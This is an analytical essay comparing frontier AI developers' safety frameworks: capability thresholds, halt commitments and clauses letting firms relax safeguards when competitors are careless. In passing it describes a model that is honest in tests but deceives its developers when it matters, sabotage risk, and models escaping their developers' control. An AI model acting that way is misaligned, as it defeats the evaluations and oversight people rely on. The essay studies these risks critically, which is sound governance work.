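Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If "e.g.", "2x" and "2020–2024" each count as one word, the earlier phrase has seven different words and the later one has five. Together they use eight different words and share four, so the Jaccard index is 4/8, or 0.5.

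G42 writes that in certain cases "further capabilities development of the model must be paused", and Microsoft writes "we will pause development and deployment". The first phrase has nine distinct words and the second has six, and they share only "development", so the index is 1/14, or 0.07. Treating "paused" and "pause" as the same word raises it only to 2/13, or 0.15.

| Measure | Google DeepMind, earlier and later | G42 and Microsoft |
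|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, single words | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard index, two-word runs | 0.11 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, unweighted | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Smith-Waterman, Wilkerson and colleagues' points | 56 | 26 |

Google DeepMind's two phrases are more alike than G42's and Microsoft's on every measure. Yet G42 and Microsoft both commit to pausing, while Google DeepMind has removed the only measurable part of its threshold. Under the earlier wording, an outsider could have estimated how fast AI improved between 2020 and 2024 and checked whether that pace had since doubled. The new wording, "historical rates", doesn't specify which years to compare with.

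Removing "2x" might not count as a real change, because "e.g." arguably made the doubling only an example. Zhu's coding rules similarly treat items introduced by "for example" as illustrations of a rule that stands without them. Removing the dates would still count, because they were the baseline for the threshold.

A sentence embedding would probably rate G42's and Microsoft's phrases as more similar, since their meanings are related. It would probably also rate Google DeepMind's two phrases as very similar, and so not detect the missing number. Embeddings could therefore fix the first error but not the second, which is more serious for anyone trying to hold a company to its threshold.

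The alignment behind the score of 56 is more useful than the score itself. In the cleaned text, it matches "substantially accelerating", skips "e.g. 2x" and matches "from". It stops there, exactly where Google DeepMind changed the terms of its threshold, because continuing past the dates to match "rates" would lose 14 points and gain only 12. A study could print the gaps and mismatches next to every high-scoring match so that an analyst could check whether each edit changed what the company has to do.

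## Comparing how specific the capability thresholds are

A word-by-word comparison can show that a company deleted a number from a threshold, but many thresholds never had one. To see how specific a threshold is, an analyst can split it into parts and note which parts the company defined.

### The parts of a threshold

Six parts are enough for most thresholds:

- **Actor:** the person or group the model would help.
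- **Task:** what they would do with the help.
- **Baseline:** the other tools they are assumed to have already.
- **Amount of help:** how much better they must do with the model than with the baseline alone.
- **Test:** the evidence that would show a model has crossed.
- **Response:** what the company does next.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies more of these elements than most. The actor is a "novice", the task is creating a known threat, and the baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The amount of help is defined more vaguely, as "meaningful" and enough for the novice to succeed. OpenAI also requires a model that reaches the threshold to have safeguards that meet the company's High standard before outsiders can use it. The threshold doesn't include a test.

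If a company leaves a part blank, it has to decide on it later, probably with a finished model waiting for release.

### Six biological thresholds

The table covers each company's threshold for helping less skilled people make known weapons, or the nearest equivalent threshold. Three rows use version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The other three use the passages that METR quoted in December 2025. Meta had published a new or updated text by July 2026, so its row may be out of date. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

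| Company | Actor | Task | Amount of help | Baseline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", and enough to succeed | Tools available in 2021 | High-standard safeguards before outside release |
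| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Reference scenarios", not described | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | Release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Complex chemical and biological workflows | Enough to succeed, and to carry out laboratory protocols consistently | What AI "uniquely" enables | Stop development if the risk is critical and Meta can't mitigate it |
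| Microsoft | "Medium-skilled", such as someone with a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated | Safeguards and release decisions that depend on the risk level |
| Amazon | Anyone who isn't a subject expert | Produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift", enough to succeed reliably | Other public research or tools | "Appropriate safeguards" |

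None of the six specifies a test result that would count as crossing the threshold, so the table has no column for the test. The types of weapons covered also differ. Anthropic's threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons in version 2.2, but the current threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons.

### Who counts as a novice

Suppose a company recruits three people for a test: a biology graduate, a physics graduate and someone who left school at 16. Anthropic's threshold covers both graduates. OpenAI's covers the biologist, but covers the physicist only if physics is a "relevant" background. Amazon's covers all three, since none of them is an expert on weapons. Microsoft would probably call the graduates medium-skilled and the school-leaver low-skilled. Its framework rates a model High if the model meaningfully helps a medium-skilled person, and Critical if it significantly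 lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

The type of actor a threshold names affects how early it takes effect. People who know less need more help from the model, so a model will probably be able to help biology graduates well before it can help school-leavers. A company whose threshold refers to complete beginners could therefore start its safeguards later than one whose threshold refers to graduates, even though its wording may sound more protective.

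Most of the six also have a threshold for helping experts create novel threats, but the names of the levels don't match. Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, as well as help for a medium-skilled person with a known one. OpenAI reserves novel threats for its Critical level, which a model reaches if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or can make a biological threat without human intervention.

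Anthropic gives the most detail on the expert case. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do something that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The threshold doesn't include a test score, but it is specific enough for two outsiders to argue usefully about whether a given model crosses it, which they couldn't do with "significantly help".

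### Help compared with what

The baseline is easy to overlook and can reverse the result. Suppose 10% of biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory task using only 2021 tools, 30% complete it using everything on the market today, including rival AI models, and 35% complete it using a company's new model. The new model's gain is 25 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but 5 over today's.

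Against OpenAI's baseline, the new model multiplies the success rate by 3.5, and the company would have a hard time arguing that this isn't meaningful. Google DeepMind's baseline gives the same ratio, though the company would still have to judge whether the extra harm is severe. Amazon measures against existing public tools. If those include other AI models, the gain is five percentage points, which may not be "material", and a 35% success rate is hardly reliable. Meta's requirement that people carry out protocols consistently would probably not be met either. Anthropic and Microsoft could each decide either way, because neither states a baseline in these thresholds. (Anthropic does state one for novel weapons: a world with only the best AI models of 2023.)

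Fixed and moving baselines also give different results over time. Suppose that five releases in a row each raise the success rate by five points, from 10% to 35%. A company that compares each model with what was already on the market never finds a gain of more than five points, while a company that compares each one with 2021 finds a gain of 25 points by the fifth release. The argument for the moving baseline is that it measures how much one more release adds to the danger, and that withholding a model no better than its competitors' may protect nobody.

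The fixed 2021 baseline gets harder to recreate every year. Testers can bar a control group from using chatbots, but they can't easily give it the internet as it was before chatbot-written text, or find students who learned biology without chatbots.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Companies also worry that a model could take over AI research and speed it up until nobody can keep track of the dangers. A framework can define this threshold either by whether the model can replace researchers or by how much faster progress becomes.

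| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the rate expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest extended rate seen without it |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
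| Google DeepMind | Any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Microsoft (Critical) | The whole research process, at a fraction of human labour costs | "Majorly accelerating" research, as part of the same condition |
| Amazon | Human researchers, with full automation of frontier development | None |

The version of Meta's safety framework that METR quoted has no threshold for automated research. Meta treats such research as something that could make other dangerous abilities worse.

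These thresholds are more specific than the biological ones, and the specifics disagree. Suppose an AI system could do all the researchers' work at three times what they cost. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, probably not Google DeepMind's, and not Microsoft's. Or suppose AI research tripled the pace of progress. That would be enough for Anthropic, provided automation was a plausible cause, but not for OpenAI's measure of speed, which requires a fivefold increase. (OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.)

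The gap between Anthropic's threshold, double the rate of progress, and OpenAI's, five times the rate, is larger than it looks because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9²), and at five times the rate, about 59,000-fold (9⁵). However, OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model may well reach High before it reaches Anthropic's threshold, so OpenAI wouldn't necessarily react later, but High requires only stronger security controls.

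A capability threshold that includes a number can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling productivity is probably easier, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

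Speed is also a late warning sign, because a company can measure it only after the acceleration has started. OpenAI calls its speed measure a "lagging indicator" for this reason. Google DeepMind's level has the same problem, since it applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate development. Anthropic counts both observed and expected acceleration, so it could in principle act earlier.

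### How the thresholds scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave each of the twelve frameworks one score for how well it describes its danger thresholds in words and another for how well it puts numbers on them. No company scored above 50% for the descriptions, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for the numbers.

The typical framework describes the danger in moderate detail but barely describes what would be enough protection against it. No company scored above 10% for a measurable threshold on how well its deployment safeguards must work, such as the share of attacks that filters have to block. All twelve companies also scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues note that words like "severe" and "acceptable" often come with no measurable condition.

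These scores apply to 2025 texts. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "measurable" risk levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code, describes its three CBRN levels as a system that "quantifies model capabilities", but the only number in those levels, apart from their labels, is the year 2021.

### The numbers that do exist

A few companies went the other way and wrote down figures. Whether those figures measure the danger is another matter.

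xAI developed the questions behind its limit on biology and chemistry answers (fewer than 1 in 20) with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The limit is checkable in a way that "significantly help" isn't, at least by anyone who has the questions. But it measures refusals, and only as an average. A model that answers 4% of the questions passes even if those are the most dangerous 4%.

The number of times people can try also matters. If every rewording of a question had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, which lowers the figure. People who know how to get round refusals will succeed more often. A 5% limit on single questions therefore gives little indication of how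 likely a determined user is to get an answer.

xAI's limit on dishonesty, for loss of control, uses MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lies in 49% of these cases would pass, which is a strange place to draw the line. And a model that was honest in tests and deceived its developers only when it mattered could get an excellent score.

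Magic's cut-off of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, only triggers further tests. Programming skill is at best a rough sign of general ability, and a model trained heavily on biology could be dangerous with a mediocre coding score. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems over time, so scores on different editions aren't directly comparable. Still, the cut-off is useful as a trigger because the test costs little to run, outsiders can run it on any model they can use, and the company can't easily argue about whether a model crossed it.

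Magic's threshold for cyberattacks uses better numbers. METR quotes one condition in which the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. Another involves an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. These figures describe the attacker and how much the model helps, so they relate much more directly to the danger than a benchmark score does. They are also harder to test, and Magic calls the levels "illustrative".

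### How Google DeepMind's thresholds lost detail

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, one cyber threshold applied to models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Another applied to models that fully automated opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the figure and replaced both thresholds with a single level, defined as enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale".

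The biological threshold changed in the same way. To reach the threshold in version 2.0, a model had to give significant help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 refers to uplift "in reference scenarios" and to severe harm, but doesn't describe the scenarios or define severe harm. The actor is now "low to medium resourced", which is slightly broader. An outsider with access to the model could have designed a test for the old threshold, but would need to know the scenarios to design one for the new threshold.

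Google DeepMind (2025) said instead that the change had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. This is partly right, because helping people with protocols is dangerous only if it leads to more harm, and a threshold based on expected harm leaves out help that changes nothing. The new wording may be closer to what matters, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so a company that defines a threshold by it could at least say how much counts as severe. OpenAI does, setting the level at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

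Version 3.1, from April 2026, kept the wording of both thresholds and didn't restore the earlier detail. It added a lower biological level, for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", and raised the recommended security for the existing levels. The new glossary defines neither "significant" nor "severe". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the lower level because it starts precautions earlier. But the reviewer also points out that the two biological levels differ only in these adjectives, and that Google doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins.

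### Are vague thresholds justified?

The main argument for qualitative thresholds is that the science isn't advanced enough to set numerical ones. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind similarly says its assessments will often be partly subjective. A benchmark cut-off also stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones once every new model scores near the top. A company that had written the cut-off into its policy would then have to amend the policy or follow a rule that no longer made sense.

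This seems right about test scores, but it doesn't explain the other blanks. Companies don't need science to choose a baseline year, define a novice or describe a reference scenario, and at least one company has done each.

The companies also have more numbers than they publish. OpenAI sets performance levels on its tests in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results, to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. Neither company puts the figures in its framework. They could have good reasons, since published test details might help people misuse a model, and OpenAI says some tests can rule out a danger but can't prove that it exists. But a company could keep most of its flexibility by publishing many of its current cut-offs in a dated annex and replacing them, with an explanation, as the tests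 become outdated.

A vague threshold can still take effect. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the company's High cyber threshold as vague and its Critical one as extremely high. Yet in August 2026, even without a numerical trigger, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities.

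The deciding factor seems to have been who had the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In February 2026, Anthropic was in a comparable position on AI research and determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for future models. The two cases involve different dangers, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an analyst should record what a company does when the evidence is unclear, because it usually will be when thresholds are vague.

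### Where the agreement is real

The frameworks largely agree on which dangers to watch. In METR's list of the threats each framework covers, all twelve except Cohere's include biological or chemical weapons. Only six companies treat automated AI research as a threat in its own right. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Magic and G42 all distinguish between helping less skilled people with biological weapons and helping to create new ones. This agreement is substantive, since companies that divide the problem in the same way can use similar tests.

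The companies agree much less on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level to outside users until its safeguards meet a standard. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon promises "appropriate" safeguards. The companies also differ on security against theft. For its severe biological threshold, Google DeepMind recommends slightly more than level 2 on the five-level scale of RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for novel weapons, but only as advice to the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses.

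Anthropic has kept similar wording for a capability threshold while changing the consequences of crossing it. According to AGORA's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, crossing a threshold under the 2024 policy triggered an upgrade in safeguards. The current threshold for known weapons still concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. But Anthropic now lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

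## Comparing commitments to halt, and exceptions for what competitors do

A promise to stop is probably the most expensive promise a company can make in a safety framework. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, and loses more if a rival releases something similar in the meantime. Between October 2024 and April 2025, six developers published frameworks that account for this second loss by referring, explicitly or implicitly, to what other companies do. A comparison of halt commitments has to record these exceptions along with the promises.

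### Seven questions about a promise to stop

METR gives a framework one mark for conditions on halting deployment and another for conditions on halting development. To separate a promise from a passing remark, an analyst can ask seven questions about each commitment:

| Question | A firm answer | A loose answer |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training, internal use and release | Release only |
| What triggers the halt? | A described ability without the safeguards listed for it | "When necessary" |
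| Which verb? | "Will", "must" | "May", "would consider" |
| Who decides? | A named officer or body | Nobody in particular |
| Who can override the decision? | Only the board, and in public | Whoever runs the company |
| What ends the halt? | Safeguards that meet a stated standard | A change of mind |
| Do rivals matter? | No | A rival's weaker safeguards are enough to lift it |

METR's count has no row for internal use, but a model that a company never releases can write much of the code for its successor. If the danger is automated AI research, a promise to withhold release does very little to reduce it. NVIDIA's sentence about mechanisms "to pause development when necessary" gives a usable answer only to the first question.

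An exception for what competitors do, which the last question covers, can undo the commitments covered by the other six. A company may use the word "must", name the officer who decides and set a standard for resuming, but elsewhere allow itself to relax the safeguards if a rival behaves worse. OpenAI puts its exception in a separate section titled "marginal risk", so an analyst who read only the passages on halting would miss it.

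### What eight companies had promised by late 2025

In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed thirteen frameworks, the twelve METR covered and one from Shanghai AI Lab. They found that at least six refer to competitors' models. The table shows their findings alongside METR's marks and SaferAI's scores for halting. All three groups read framework texts from 2025.

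| Company | What stops | Wording on stopping | How rivals' models count | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Training and release | A commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | 50% |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Release at the High level, development at Critical | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | It could lower its safeguards, on several conditions | 50% |
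| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Release and development | Conditions for accepting the risk of "further development or deployment" | It may lower security if similar public models have weaker security | Under 25% |
| Meta | Release and development | Stop development if a critical risk can't be mitigated | A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without it | 50% |
| Microsoft | Release and development | "We will pause development and deployment" | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | 25% |
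| Amazon | Release | No deployment without adequate safeguards | It counts only uplift beyond public research and tools | 25% |
| G42 | Release and development | In certain cases, development "must be paused" | No provision identified | 25% |
| xAI | Release | A condition on release only | No provision identified | 50% |

Five of the eight companies have since rewritten or updated these texts, or announced that they would.

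Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave no company more than 50%, the score they use for a structured approach with important gaps. Magic and NVIDIA scored 25%, Naver scored less, and Cohere scored zero. OpenAI's place among the top four is uncertain because the study's appendix gives it only 25%.

Google DeepMind has both of METR's marks but the lowest SaferAI score of the eight, while xAI has one mark and a top score. METR and SaferAI were measuring different things, but Google DeepMind's low score is probably also due to the passage's wording. It describes when a risk is acceptable, and the reader has to infer that the company will stop when the risk isn't.

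The table has no columns for who decides, who can override the decision, or what ends a halt. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final say on steps such as pausing development. Of the passages above, only OpenAI's gives a clear condition for resuming. Anthropic's current policy is more explicit about these questions.

### Marginal risk and the clauses built on it

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk. Williams and colleagues think it is generally sensible for companies to measure marginal risk, since nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe. They object to one baseline, the models that competitors have already released.

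The case for such an exception is the same as for a moving baseline in a capability threshold. If attackers can use a rival's equally capable model, a company's filters on its own model may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also fear the competitive disadvantage, although no framework gives that as a reason. They connect this fear to what Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 essay on if-then commitments, called a "high-stakes, global technology race".

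Six companies have turned this idea into rules, and the rules differ a good deal.

OpenAI's exception for what competitors do is the most detailed. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such exception.

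Google DeepMind's 2024 framework didn't mention competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it deleted that line in September 2025. It kept a narrower exception for the security of model weights, which it may relax if a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, which is an argument for acting together but doesn't release Google from its own commitments.

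Meta's definition of a "critical" model depends on what other models are available. A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally capable models, neither is critical, because the attack could happen using the other. The promise to stop would then never take effect. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

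Microsoft and Amazon say less about competitors. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon refers to "existing tools", which may or may not include competitors' models.

Anthropic's clause began as an emergency provision. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen restrictions if, for instance, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the condition was much easier to meet. Another developer only had to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its share of the added risk "would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government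 to regulate.

### When every firm may match the weakest

Four hypothetical firms, A to D, sell equally capable models. Their filters block 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively, of attempts to get help with a weapon. Attackers are spread evenly across the four products and do not switch. Each firm is allowed to lower its filters to the level of its weakest rival, and Firms A, B and C do so in turn.

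| | Firm A blocks | Firm B blocks | Firm C blocks | Firm D blocks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 19% |
| After A matches D | 60% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 28% |
| After B matches D | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| After C matches D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The success rate more than doubles, although no firm's filters are ever weaker than the weakest at the start. But if every attacker knew about Firm D and moved to its product, 40% of attempts would succeed from the beginning, and the other firms' decisions would not affect the rate. The companies' argument is correct in that case. If half the attackers moved, the rate would rise from 29% to 40%.

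OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little by itself. If Firms A, B and C each block 61% of attempts, about 39% of all attempts succeed instead of 40%. The required level of protection also falls when the rival's does. If Firm D later drops to 30% and the others follow to 31%, about 69% of attempts succeed, compared with 26% if the three had kept their original filters.

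Only the condition about overall risk has real force. Firm A's first step raises the rate from 19% to 28%, and Firm A could hardly call that increase meaningless in an honest assessment. But to make that assessment, it has to know how many attackers would switch, and nobody publishes that number.

Protections can start to decline even if no firm is careless. Suppose Firm D stops 85% of attempts, partly by monitoring accounts, but Firm A sees only the model's answers and estimates that Firm D stops 60%. Firm A then weakens its filters until they stop 61%. Firm A is now the weakest of the four, so Firm D may relax its own protection to 62%. Both firms followed their policies, but the weakest protection on the market fell from 80% (Firm C's) to 61%.

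### What would have to be true

Williams and colleagues consider that last error likely. A company that wants to use a competitor clause has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own won't add meaningfully to the total risk. The frameworks don't explain how a company would do any of this. Even judging one's own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model means relying on model cards and press releases, which may be exaggerated, and on the model's visible behaviour, which doesn't reveal every safeguard. Commercial pressure pushes any error toward concluding that the clause applies.

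Whether the total risk stays the same also depends on the kind of danger. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that it does so only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths can complement each other. The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it even if the first is no more careful.

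The argument for exceptions based on what competitors do is weakest for loss of control. If one badly safeguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% with two independent models and about 9.6% with ten. The second model's chance of escape is the same whether or not the first was dangerous. A company worried about automated research should therefore be especially reluctant to use its rivals as the baseline.

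Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could fall even if every assessment were accurate. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow. In the slower version, which they compare to a frog in warming water, each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody adds up the increases. Ten successive increases of 5% would raise the total risk by 63%. Meta could contribute to this without invoking an exception for competitors' actions. It considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release anything below its critical level, and other companies may then measure their own models against Meta's.

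Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely in the way competitor clauses do. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That sets the baseline at good current practice, whereas a competitor clause lets a company compare itself with a competitor whose practice is poor. Williams and colleagues remark that no airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. They concede that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason this way about a virus that many laboratories already hold, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

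A company that put a safeguard in place and later removed it also faces a legal risk, because it can't easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Some courts have stopped asking whether the harm would have happened without a given defendant's conduct. If a worker breathed asbestos in five mines, and any two would have caused the disease, each mine owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five are liable.

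The Frontier Model Forum raised a version of this worry in June 2025, four months before GovAI's brief. It warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common industry practices might help. All four of the Forum's founders are on GovAI's list, so companies themselves have acknowledged the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what the common practices would be. The EU's Code of Practice seems to allow comparisons with open models for security against theft, but it is unclear whether it allows them for other safeguards.

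### How Anthropic removed its unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment implied that Anthropic could resume after a halt once its safeguards met that standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026. Its introduction describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

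Anthropic also wrote that the old policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That isn't quite accurate, since version 2.2 contained the clause about another developer passing a threshold. The old rule was a firm default with an exception Anthropic might use, whereas under the new rule, rivals' conduct determines whether there is any commitment to delay.

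The commitments to delay are now in an appendix about competitors, apart from the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has three scenarios:

| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | A competitor has a better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost |
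| What stops | Development and deployment, as needed | Development and deployment, as needed | Not necessarily anything |
| Verb | "Will delay" | "Will delay" | "Will make a significant effort" to match it |
| What ends it | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or Anthropic no longer believing it has a significant lead | Matching or exceeding those competitors' safeguards, as far as Anthropic can tell | Not applicable |

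The commitments are worded as firmly as before, but the conditions that trigger them have changed, and the most common situation may be one that no row covers. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models. Two of the rivals can argue convincingly that their models are safe, and the third has hardly any safeguards. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires strong evidence about all the competitors. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, even if its safeguards are worse than those of two of its three rivals. If the third rival went out of business, Anthropic would have to catch up with the other two before continuing.

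Anthropic commits to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, so it has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals, just as it has none when a rival is careless. It expects that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, stay in place until it has confirmed that a rival has dropped theirs.

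The term "highly capable" narrows the commitments further, because a model qualifies only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace one of the world's leading experts in designing biological weapons wouldn't trigger a delay under the appendix unless it also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's plan for that danger includes safeguards but no provision for stopping.

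Any edit to the research threshold also changes when the halt commitments apply. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic chose this rule because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could do a very large part of the research without triggering the promise to delay.

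Anthropic answers the governance questions better than most companies. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight trust, must both approve the report. If Anthropic uses such an argument while judging the industry's total risk to be high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Only the board can approve changes to the policy, and it must consult the trust first.

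These rules make it harder for an executive to quietly use competitors' actions as a reason not to halt, but they don't set a level of risk at which the company must refuse to make an exception.

### The threshold arrives

The appendix became a practical matter within nine months. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to state that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in a document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Five days before the filing, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),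 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

It isn't obvious how this determination fits the appendix, because the determination was about the company's pace, while the appendix applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. Since the first scenario includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", the natural reading is that the appendix now applies or soon will. Anthropic would then be committed to a delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor close to one has contained the risk. With several well-funded companies near the frontier, either would be hard to obtain. So Anthropic may well have met the most important threshold in its policy without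 being committed to delay anything as a result.

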